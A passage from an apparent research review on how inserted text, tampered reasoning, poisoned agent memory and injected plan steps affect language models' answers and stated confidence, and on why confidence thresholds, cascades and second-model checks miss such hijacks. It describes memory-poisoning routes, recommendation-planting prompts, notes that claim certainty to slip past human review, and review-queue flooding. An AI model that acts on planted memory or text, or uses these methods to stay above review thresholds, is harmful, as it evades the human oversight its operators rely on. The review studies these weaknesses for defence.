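The most common outcome was that the model neither noticed the inserted text nor resisted it. Across all the models, kinds of inserted text and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, so a model that is good at spotting inserted text isn't necessarily good at resisting it. But Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the edits to its reasoning that it flagged and fewer than four in ten of the others. The model was asked about authorship after it had finished, so its own change of position may have alerted it to the edit.

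The detection rate also depends on how the researchers ask. The standard question allowed only a one-word choice with no reasoning. With the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning.

For Claude and other closed models, the "reasoning" in this experiment was a block of text in the visible reply, with the real reasoning mode switched off. The results may not carry over to hidden reasoning, which providers train separately from ordinary replies in style and content. Preferences have no right answer, so resistance here measures consistency, not accuracy. Since newer Claude models reject prefills, outside researchers can't repeat this exact test on them.

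### What happens to confidence

These three studies counted answers, expressions of doubt and detections. None measured a model's self-reported numerical confidence before and after an edit to its reasoning, and such measurements are rare.

The study by von Recum and colleagues comes closest to measuring confidence, because agreement among its eight continuations can serve as a confidence estimate. The researchers also counted the problems on which all eight continuations were correct. That share was generally high but was lowest after paraphrasing, the condition in which the models' reasoning sounded most assured. The published shares don't show whether the wrong continuations gave many different answers, which would lower this estimate, or all gave the same one, which would keep it high.

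Other studies measured stated confidence but varied the amount of reasoning, not its content. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) used prompts to set how much reasoning a model wrote, from none to more than a few sentences, and reports that reasoning can make models overconfident. It warns that stated confidence may partly reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning is. That would fit Obadinma and Zhu's finding that Llama-3-8B's stated confidence jumped on one question set when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. If fluency does raise stated confidence, a smooth paraphrase of the reasoning should raise a model's stated confidence while lowering its accuracy.

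There is some evidence that the doubt a model expresses in its text is connected to the confidence number it states. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained models to state better confidence numbers without giving them examples of self-checking. The training also led the models to write longer answers with more checking when their confidence was low, and shorter ones when it was high. The experiment did not test whether deleting expressions of doubt from the text would raise the stated confidence.

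*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after. The first number estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, and the second estimates how likely its particular answer is to be correct. The gap between them shows how much the reasoning changed the model's certainty. Because the model gives the first number before it reasons, an edit to the reasoning would affect only the second. A large rise doesn't prove tampering, since sound reasoning that solves a hard problem should also raise confidence. A false document that the model reads before giving either number can also shift both equally, leaving the gap unchanged.

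## False entries in an agent's memory, notes and plans

A false statement in an agent's memory can affect every later session that reads it, long after the page it came from has left the context, whereas an edit to a model's reasoning affects one answer. The studies in this section measured how models worded text, whether agents stored false entries, or what agents did after reading them. None compared an agent's stated confidence or token probabilities with and without the false entry, so any effect on confidence can only be inferred from behaviour.

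### From a web page to a background fact

An agent works in sessions, each with a fresh context. A memory system carries information between them by saving text at the end of one session and adding some of it to the context of a later one. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks through memory, describe this cycle with two formulas:

Writing: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

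Reading: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request in session t, and τₜ is the session's full record, including the request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the final reply. Mₜ is the memory after the session. U is the process that turns a session into stored text, such as summarising it, extracting facts or merging them with older entries. ρ is the search that finds stored text relevant to a new request, and cₜ is the text it returns, which the system places before the request.

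An attacker who controls one tool result can add false text to it. That text becomes part of τₜ, U may store it, and ρ may return it many sessions later. Neither formula requires the system to track who wrote which part.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent reads about a backup product called Northvault in session 1. In session 9, a manager who needs servers running again within an hour of a failure asks the agent which product to buy.

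| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Vendor's page, session 1 | In our own tests, Northvault restored most servers within an hour |
| Agent's summary | Northvault reports that it restores servers within an hour |
| Memory entry | Northvault restores servers within an hour |
| Recommendation, session 9 | Northvault is established to restore servers within an hour, so it is the best choice |

The summary drops "most" and "our own tests", and the memory entry drops "reports". Suppose the agent at first gave Northvault a 30% chance of meeting the one-hour limit, and vendor pages like this one are truthful 60% of the time. The page can then multiply the odds by at most 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, by the limit given earlier for reports from imperfect sources, which raises the chance to at most 39%. If a rival product has an 80% chance based on independent tests, the agent should recommend the rival.

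An agent that treats the memory entry as settled might instead put Northvault's chance of being fast enough at 95% and recommend it. The agent's confidence in its recommendation then rises from 80% to 95%, but the chance that the recommended product is fast enough falls from 80% to 39%. If the company reviews only recommendations with confidence below 90%, it will not review this one, although it would have reviewed the better one.

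### How hedging and origin disappear

Models tend to make text sound more certain when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge which version sounded more certain. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-mini's judgments matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did, though people often disagree about such comparisons.

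The changes can also accumulate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% of them sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. Some memory systems revise old entries as new material arrives, so a stored claim may also be rewritten several times.

Summaries have the same problem. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked phrases such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents and had three models summarise or simplify the documents. Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked findings into definite statements. The instruction reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

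Neither study involved agent memory, but *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found a similar tendency in mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. The test conversations included a casual remark that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. Both products stored this as an unqualified, dated fact for all five phrasings tested, while a control system that saved each message word for word kept the tentative wording. A third product, Zep, stored no unqualified fact when the claim was worded with "probably", but stored one for 11 of 12 people when the claim was presented as a rumour.

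In *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), this kind of loss accounted for 55% of the bad memory entries drawn from hearsay in conversation, but only 7% of those drawn from business email. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) later restated the 55% as a share of all entries, dropping the qualifier that it covered only bad ones.

The later paper also tested a remedy, which was to write the doubt about each claim in a labelled field for its source and certainty instead of in brackets. Two Claude models compressed notes on 60 claims under a tight word limit. With Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of cases when it was in a labelled field and 14% when it was in brackets. With Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help.

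Software faults can also erase or distort the record of a memory entry's origin without an attacker. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar entries and rebuilt their data from a fixed list of fields. This step silently deleted any record of origin not on the list, including the number of earlier entries that supported the merged one. Another fault sometimes counted the same entry twice, so a claim could appear to have more support than it did.

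### How agents treat flat statements, hedges and named sources

Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* experiments also tested what agents do with the stored text. An agent controlled access to a system, and its memory contained the false claim that Alice was an administrator. Kwon varied only the wording of the claim and counted how often the agent gave Alice access she should not have had.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
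|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated flatly | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests in the test, because the models in effect granted everything the false claim would have permitted. Naming a user as the source made little difference except on Haiku, but adding a hedge usually made a large difference. A memory system that removes a hedge therefore removes the part of the entry most likely to make the agent hesitate.

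Some hedges had almost no effect. Four of the five models granted access as often with "reportedly" as with the flat statement. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4 granted access in only about 5% of cases across several kinds of hearsay wording.

Kwon chose not to ask for confidence ratings, but three models' explanations of their decisions suggest that models can take the same action with different degrees of certainty. All three granted access equally often when the claim was marked "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama restated the claim as fact, without mentioning the doubt in any of the 19 grants checked. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 and granted access anyway, so it may have been less sure but willing to act on weak evidence. A study that records only decisions can't show whether a model was certain or acted despite doubt, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its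 decision.

Tagging the memory entry as "unverified" reduced wrongful grants from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%. A strong instruction to distrust the memory stopped wrongful grants, but it also made the agents refer every request to a person when the memory was correct. When the three models tested also had a reliable staff directory, they decided every case correctly.

This kind of error can also happen without an attack. In other tests, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role, and the memory system never received the update. Sonnet then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. All these scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often such errors occur in real use.

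### How false entries enter memory and return

An agent may save a statement because someone tells it to, because its standing instructions are to save useful information, or because its context is full and it has to summarise. Some agents also save completed tasks as reusable procedures. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested all four routes on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. Its benchmark has 3,240 cases in which a document, message or tool result contains text that an attacker wants the agent to remember.

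They first checked whether the text, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory after the session. If it was, they asked a related question in a new session and checked whether the agent's response reflected it. The second rate in each pair below covers only cases where the agent had stored the text.

| What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence |
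|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A request that takes effect after a likely user reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated many times | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

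The overall success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results. Both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the design of the agents. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

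The plausible false fact is closest to the Northvault example. It needs no instruction, and it almost never worked on OpenClaw. Repetition was much more effective because the summarising step treats a repeated claim as important, even if all the copies come from one source. The benchmark used only one model, and it supplied the text of emails, Slack messages and web pages directly instead of having the agent fetch it.

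An attack on email assistants succeeded more often. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent messages containing false or misleading information, such as a new address for a colleague. Across four models, the five agents tested stored the information about 98% of the time, and it affected a later task about 60% of the time. The high storage rate is probably because many current agents save nearly every interaction.

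### Five memory systems compared

*MemoryDojo* tested different memory systems on the same agent tasks. It contains 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack, with up to 60 sessions in each. In the main tests, one tool result in the first session contained an attacker's instruction, such as to send money or recommend a certain hotel. The attacker did nothing after that, and the researchers counted how often the agent carried out the instruction in later sessions.

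The table gives results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. For the third column, another model revised the attack text to suit each memory system. The last two columns come from longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work and began with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation already in memory.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected: original text | Later tasks affected: revised text | Later tasks affected: after a long history | Sequences affected at least once: after a long history |
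|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 5.3% | 45% |

With the original text, four of the systems stored some form of the instruction at least 97% of the time, so storage explains little of the difference between them. Retrieval varied much more, from 33% of later tasks with Graphiti to 90% with A-MEM. In one banking sequence, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short extracted facts, which did not include the instruction. Mem0 stored the instruction in only 61% of cases, perhaps because its fact extraction discarded it, just as this kind of compression can discard a hedge.

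Agents didn't always follow the instruction after retrieving it. With the original text, they followed it in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, but in only 14% with Mem0. With the revised text, the rate rose to 64% for Letta. The model also mattered. Agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta retrieved the revised text in every later session but followed it in only 15%.

The revised text had a delayed effect. With all five memory systems, agents carried out the instruction more often in later sessions than in the session where they first read it. For A-MEM, the rate was 19% in the first session and 44% in later ones. A security test that stopped after the first session would have missed much of the effect.

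False entries also produced copies. The benchmark excluded retrieved memories from each new record, but if an agent mentions or acts on a false entry, the record of that session can still become another entry. With the revised text and A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the attacker's text also retrieved at least one of these later entries. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

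Copies should not raise an agent's confidence, because they all depend on the same source. In the Northvault example, one vendor page justified multiplying the odds by 1.5. An agent that found three copies and treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and its estimate would rise to 59% instead of 39%. *MemoryDojo* did not measure whether agents make this mistake. Its attacks were mostly instructions to act, so its success rates may not apply to false facts.

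### Competition from legitimate memories

Many early tests started with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user plants false records by asking an agent questions. In the initial tests, the attack inserted its records more than 95% of the time and gave later users wrong results in over 70% of cases on most datasets.

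*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records. The false memory made requests about one patient return another patient's data. The study compared an empty memory with one that held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question.

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per request | GPT-4o mini: wrong patient | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong patient |
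|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The last two rows also involved more attack messages, but adding messages alone had made little difference. False entries probably have to compete with good ones for space in the search results. If the search returns only three entries, two good ones about the right patient leave little room for false ones, but when it returns ten, the false ones appear again. The test used only one pair of patients and one question. It measured how often the attack injected its false records and how often the agent looked up the wrong patient, but not the agent's confidence.

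*MemoryDojo* supports this explanation on a larger scale. Adding the long conversation history made the attack less successful against every memory system. With A-MEM and Memora, retrieval of the attacker's text fell by more than 30 percentage points, but agents that did retrieve it followed it about as often as before, in roughly 12% of sessions. For these two systems, the older memories mainly kept the false text out of the context rather than making the agent more sceptical of it.

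Success rates measured with an empty memory therefore overstate the risk to an agent that has been in use for a while. But the total number of memories matters less than how many concern the same subject. An agent with thousands of entries may have none about a new supplier, so few other entries would compete with a false claim about that supplier. Low rates per task can also add up over a sequence of tasks. With Memora and a long history, the attack affected only about 5% of later tasks but 45% of the sequences.

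### Altered plans

Agents also keep working notes within a session. Some web agents write a plan before they start and reread it after each step. A plan with injected steps is the closest tested case to a tampered scratchpad, because the agent reads those steps as its own earlier work.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested this on Agent-E, which has a separate planning component, and on Browser-use, which does not. Both agents used GPT-4o. The attacker could change the stored plan or history but not the user's request or the web pages. Making these changes requires access to wherever the agent keeps its context, such as an unprotected file, an outside storage service or a browser extension.

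Two defences against instructions hidden in web pages greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection, but with them in place, altered context still led Agent-E to leak private data in 46% of tests and Browser-use to do so in up to 63%. Added steps worked best when they seemed to follow from the user's task, and Agent-E usually rejected unrelated ones.

The type of question also made a large difference. When the added step fitted the task, Agent-E gave the attacker's answer in 19% of runs on factual questions and 95% on opinion questions. A model can often check a factual answer against its training or the web, but a question such as which product was the most influential has no correct answer to check against. Product recommendations have the same weakness, which may help explain why companies have tried to influence them. Patlan and colleagues recorded answers and actions, so the 95% rate doesn't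 measure the agent's confidence.

### Attempts to plant recommendations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to insert themselves into AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its security researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. Most were behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

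Such a memory can have a wider effect than a single false fact because it can change how much weight the assistant gives to everything the company publishes. If the agent in the earlier example believed that Northvault's pages were truthful 95% of the time instead of 60%, it could justifiably raise its estimate from 30% to 89% after reading the same page.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants stored the request or changed a later recommendation. It used a fictional website to demonstrate a successful attempt. Its example of a finance chief who signs a costly contract after a biased recommendation is hypothetical. Its researchers noted that success varied between assistants and over time. Some previously reported attacks on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked.

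In May 2026, the security firm Socket described TrapDoor, a later campaign to steal cryptocurrency through 34 software packages. Yang and colleagues cite it in passing among reports that highlight the risk of lasting changes to an agent's behaviour.

At least one summary of Microsoft's findings treats the attempts as harm that has already happened. The summary, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database titled *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, gives the number of companies as over 50.

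## When only uncertain cases go to human review

The company in the Northvault example sent a recommendation to a person only if the agent's confidence was below 90%. Many real systems work similarly. The operator sets a confidence threshold, answers above it take effect automatically, and a person checks the rest. This saves a lot of work when the model is sure of most cases, and it is reasonably safe as long as most mistakes fall among the cases the model is unsure of.

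Decision models such as gpt-6-luna suit a system that sends only uncertain cases to human review, because they return a probability for every option. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking example from Jev's documentation, in which the software approves a transfer if the model's confidence is above 0.9 and leaves the decision to a person if it is below 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, a service might send a person every case with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

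The people who write the text a model evaluates often have a stake in the decision. Customers write the complaints that a model routes, and companies draft the contract clauses that a model screens. If one of them wants a wrong answer to take effect without review, the text they insert has to change the answer and keep the model's confidence above the review threshold.

### Setting the threshold from clean cases

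Operators rarely have many attacks to test against, but they have plenty of ordinary cases, so they can set the threshold by how many false alarms they will accept. In their study of news articles, Yao and colleagues accepted a false alarm rate of about 5%. They ran 100 clean articles through the model, sorted them by the probability of the chosen topic, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest value, so at most four of the 100 can fall below it. If later articles come from the same source, the chance that a clean one triggers an alarm is at most 5 in 101, averaged over the possible choices of the 100 articles.

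That limit applies only to clean articles. The rule uses no information about attacks, so any number of tampered articles could pass. The threshold also depends on a handful of unusually difficult articles. For the three systems in the main test, most clean answers had probabilities near 1.00, but the threshold was between 0.62 and 0.70.

### Do hijacks lower confidence?

Yao and colleagues first checked whether hijacked answers have lower confidence than clean ones. They took 200 articles, gave each a random wrong topic as the attacker's target, and inserted five kinds of text that named the target, each in three positions. Depending on the system, 15% to 54% of the attempts hijacked the answer. The table gives the AUROC for using lower confidence to distinguish hijacked answers from clean answers on the same articles.

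| System | Description | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | OpenAI decision model, used through an API | 0.90 |
| NLI encoder | Classifier that judges whether a text implies a statement, run locally | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K3 | General model from Moonshot, used through an API | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | General model from Alibaba, used through an API | 0.86 |
| open-bosun | Small open decision model, run locally | 0.55 |

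On four of the five systems, low confidence was a good sign of a hijack. On open-bosun it was hardly better than guessing.

The AUROC also depended on the task. It was between 0.81 and 1.00 when the same systems sorted encyclopedia entries into companies, athletes, animals and films, but between 0.44 and 0.75 when they sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into four overlapping categories. The systems got about a quarter of the clean Yahoo questions wrong, and when a model is often unsure of ordinary cases, the difference in uncertainty between those and hijacked cases is probably smaller.

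### Why a good ranking can still let hijacks through

Suppose an operator can send at most 5% of clean articles to human review. Out of 100 clean articles, the model gives 85 a probability of 1.00, ten a probability between 0.65 and 0.80, and five a probability of 0.65 or below. The operator therefore flags anything at or below 0.65. An attacker then hijacks some articles, and the model gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.80. The AUROC is 0.85, because each wrong answer has a lower probability than 85 of the 100 clean ones. But the system flags none of the hijacked articles, because 0.80 is above the threshold. To flag them, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.80, which would send 15% of clean articles to review, three times the limit.

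A confidence threshold just high enough to flag a particular hijack also flags every clean answer with lower confidence. Averaged over all hijacks, the share of clean answers flagged is 1 − AUROC. At an AUROC of 0.75, that average is 25%, far above a 5% limit on false alarms.

Yao and colleagues measured the effect on the three systems they used through an API, with 200 new articles and a threshold set using 100 others. They added a false editors' note like the one in the sports example. In a second version of the note, they also claimed that the topic was certain and asked for a confident answer. They wrote this version by hand without testing it on any model first.

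The main measure is the missed share, the fraction of hijacked answers that the threshold lets through. For the simple note, it was 67% on gpt-6-luna, 51% on Kimi-K3 and 70% on Qwen3.8-Flash. For the version that claimed certainty, it was 99% to 100% on all three. Hijacked answers still tended to have lower confidence than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91 for the simple note and 0.70 to 0.79 for the version that claimed certainty.

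The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 attacked articles.

| System | Simple note: hijacked | Simple note: passed | With claim of certainty: hijacked | With claim of certainty: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 600 | 400 | 990 | 980 |
| Kimi-K3 | 270 | 140 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 210 | 140 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The claim of certainty caused more hijacks and made the model more confident in the hijacked answers. On gpt-6-luna, the number of hijacks rose from about 600 to 990. If the missed share had stayed at 67%, about 660 of those would have passed without review. About 320 more passed because of the model's higher confidence. The typical probability of a hijacked answer rose from 0.68, close to the threshold, to 0.96.

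A reviewer might see little sign of such an attack. Suppose a newsroom uses gpt-6-luna to sort 1,000 articles a day, and ten of them contain the simple note. About 4% of the clean articles trigger an alarm, so the reviewer gets roughly 40 clean articles and two hijacked ones, while four more hijacked articles go to the wrong section without review. If the ten notes also claim certainty, nearly all ten articles go to the wrong section, and the reviewer's queue looks normal.

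### How firm these figures are

The result for the claim of certainty is much firmer than the result for the simple note. The threshold depends on the few articles out of 100 with the lowest confidence scores, so a different 100 could move it a lot. When Yao and colleagues resampled the articles to account for this, the plausible range for the simple note's missed share was 21% to 100% across the three systems. The measured share for the simple note was between 42% and 76% across four test runs, compared with 92% to 100% in the two runs that added the claim of certainty.

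The AUROC used clean answers only from articles that the attack had hijacked, while the threshold came from other articles. This difference explains part, but not most, of the gap between ranking and stopping. With a threshold based on the clean versions of the hijacked articles, the missed share was still 36% to 98% for the simple note and 84% to 100% for the claim of certainty.

Milder wording had an intermediate effect. A bare statement that the label was certain gave a missed share of 67% to 92%. An automated search for more persuasive text, with access to the models' probabilities, added little on the three API systems because the handwritten note already worked almost every time. But on open-bosun, the search produced hijacked answers that were more confident than the clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.20. A confidence threshold on that system would send clean articles to a person before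 hijacked ones.

None of the prompts told the models to ignore instructions inside the article, and doing so might have reduced the number of hijacks. The study also tested thresholds only on news articles with four possible topics.

### Raising the threshold

An obvious response is to require more confidence before an answer takes effect. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested decision models on 1,440 simulated web pages. Each page showed figures, and the model had to click the button with the right answer to a comparison or calculation. In one version of the attack, a comment on the page stated a false result. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows what would happen to Jev 1.13's answers at two confidence thresholds.

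| Page | Threshold | Correct answers that take effect | Wrong answers that take effect | Answers sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 1,242 | 9 | 189 |
| Clean | 0.95 | 1,089 | 2 | 349 |
| False comment | 0.80 | 228 | 696 | 516 |
| False comment | 0.95 | 20 | 464 | 956 |

On pages with a false comment, the higher threshold reduced the number of wrong clicks by a third, from 696 to 464. The share of wrong answers among those that took effect still rose, from 75% to 96%, because the comment had made the model less sure of its correct answers and the higher threshold sent nearly all of them to review. The review queue also became much longer and included almost twice as many clean pages.

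Results differed for other models and kinds of text. The researchers looked at tasks that each model had answered correctly on the clean page but got wrong after the attack. When the comment stated a false result, 61% of gpt-6-luna's wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.80, compared with 16% when the comment misstated what the figures meant. For Microsoft Decision-1, the shares were 85% and 68%. A threshold that works fairly well against one kind of false text may therefore do little against another, even on the same model.

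### Differences between systems

A larger comparison found that thresholds work well on some systems and fail almost completely on others. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven decision models on 240 real records from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints, classifying contract clauses and checking whether a password found in code was real. They tried to force each wrong option for every record, making 990 attempts per model. A program wrote text to add to the record and used the probabilities the model returned to improve that text.

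When a model's original decision was correct, the attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Jev 1.14, the most resistant system, and 99% of the time on GLiNER2.5, the least resistant. A typical success took between 17 and 72 queries, depending on the system. Attacking all seven systems cost about $32 in total.

The researchers then applied a threshold of 0.85 and counted how many confident decisions an attack could change while the new answer also stayed at 0.85 or above:

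- On Jev 1.13, Jev 1.14, Cloudflare's clef and the open model strands-2B, between 0.3% and 4.9%.
- On gpt-6-luna and the open model decider-4b, about one in five.
- On GLiNER2.5, nearly nine in ten.

The attack changed between 32% and 69% of the first four systems' correct answers. But their typical confidence in the new answer was only 0.61 to 0.75, so most of the hijacks would have gone to a person. GLiNER2.5 typically gave the attacker's answer a probability of 0.99. It was also the least accurate model on clean records, at 65%.

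High confidence in the right answer protected some systems more than others. Attacks changed 62% of Jev's decisions in the quarter where it was least confident on the clean record, but only 21% in the quarter where it was most confident. They changed between 84% and 92% of gpt-6-luna's decisions in every quarter, so high confidence gave it almost no protection.

The result for gpt-6-luna seems much better than in the news test, where 98% of the articles with a claim of certainty became hijacks that passed. The threshold was higher in this test, 0.85 instead of somewhere between 0.62 and 0.70, and the tasks were different. The search also stopped as soon as the answer changed and didn't go on to raise the model's confidence. An attacker who knows about the threshold would keep going, so the *JevBreak* figures probably understate what such an attacker could get through. In the news test, a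 hijack that claimed certainty typically had a probability of 0.96 on gpt-6-luna, enough to pass either threshold.

Other studies also differ on whether a successful attack leaves the system uncertain. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev as a screen for harmful requests. The most effective attack softened Jev's verdict on 19 of the 79 requests it had flagged, and seven of those changed to a pass. All seven had low confidence, so a threshold would have sent them to a person. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found that small open guardrail models were on average no less certain of a decision after an attack had reversed it.

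### Asking a second model or asking twice

If one model's confidence is unreliable, an operator could compare two models' answers and send the case to a person when they differ. This works well when the models' mistakes are independent, because two models that each err on 5% of cases would both be wrong on 0.25% of them. But when both models read the same inserted text, their mistakes are no longer independent.

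Yao and colleagues tested this with the note that claimed certainty. When an article had fooled one API system, a second system also chose the attacker's topic 99% to 100% of the time. When they asked the same model again with different wording and reordered options, it chose the attacker's topic on every hijacked article.

They also built a combined check, which sends an article to a person if the two phrasings give different topics or if confidence in the first answer is low. On Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, it missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks, no better than the confidence threshold alone. On gpt-6-luna, the two phrasings gave different topics for 7 of the 100 clean articles used to set the threshold, so disagreement alone exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

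Checking with a second system may be more useful when the attacker has tuned the text to one system. Birur and colleagues sent text that had worked on gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's Decisions API to the same model through the ordinary chat interface. It worked only 28% of the time, compared with 76.5% for text they had developed for the chat interface. When Hu and colleagues tried attacks developed against Jev on eight open models, the attacks changed between 34% and 52% of the correct answers. In these tests the second system would often have disagreed with the first, though that might not hold once an attacker tests against both.

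The *JevBreak* results also show that the systems' weaknesses overlap. All seven systems had originally given the right answer in 641 of the combinations of a record and a wrong option. The attack succeeded on every system in 72 of these, and on at least one system in all 641. An operator therefore can't assume that a second model will be strong where the first is weak. However, the program wrote separate text for each system, so the results don't show that one piece of text would have fooled all seven.

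### Filling the review queue

An attacker can also do harm by making a model less certain. In *JevBreak*, attacks that failed to change the answer still lowered confidence below 0.85 in 66% to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted. The answers were still correct, but a person would have had to check them.

Suppose a company's model handles 10,000 complaints a day and sends the 4% on which its confidence falls below a threshold, or 400, to reviewers who can read 500. An attacker submits 500 extra complaints containing text that pushes the model's confidence below the threshold on 80% of them. The queue doubles to 800, and 300 complaints go unread each day. Some of these may be hijacks that the threshold had correctly flagged. The company could lower the threshold to shorten the queue, but more hijacks would then take effect without review.

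Added text can cause a model to refer a case for further review without arguing for any answer. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studied automated screening of web requests. When harmless requests were padded with meaningless characters, one model referred 97% of them to a slower check, although the operator's limit for ordinary requests was 5%.

Hu and colleagues measured both kinds of harm together. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and confidently, attacked them in up to twelve ways, from reordering the options to giving direct commands, and applied a threshold of 0.80. The table shows what would happen to the attacked cases on three of the twelve models. Its first column is calculated from the other published figures.

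| Model | Correct answer takes effect | Wrong answer takes effect | Case goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Kev-4B | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Decider-4B | 45% | 33% | 22% |

Each model still gave a correct answer without review in a little under half of the cases. In the remaining cases, Kev-4B mostly gave low-confidence answers, which create work for reviewers, while Decider-4B more often gave a wrong answer with high confidence. On unattacked questions, more than 99% of Jev's answers were above the threshold, so an operator who tested only those questions would expect almost no review work.

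These averages include mild edits that rarely changed anything. The strongest attacks on Jev gave it a direct command or imitated a notice from an administrator. Under those attacks, more than 95% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong. With a flawed argument that contained no command, the figure was 82%.

When Jev's threshold was raised to 0.99, wrong answers took effect in about 3% of attacked cases, down from 14%, but the share sent to a person rose from 41% to 62%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many extra cases the reviewers can handle and how well they spot the inserted text. In *JevBreak*, the text often named the attacker's answer openly, so a careful reader would probably notice it, but a reviewer rushing through an overfull queue might miss it.

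## Routing between models, declining to answer, and grading

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so many systems send doubtful cases to a stronger model instead. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every query first. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns its answer. Otherwise, a more capable and more expensive model answers the query.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost per query depends on how often the cheap model passes a query on:

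average cost = cost of cheap model + (share passed on × cost of strong model)

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per query and the strong one costs 20. If the cascade tries the cheap model first and passes 20% of queries to the strong one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units per query, a quarter of the cost of using the strong model for everything. If it passes on 80%, the average is 17 units. Above 95%, the cascade costs more than the strong model alone, because each query passed on incurs the cost of both models.

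As with human review, operators often set the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary queries falls below it. Altered queries can change the share of queries below the threshold.

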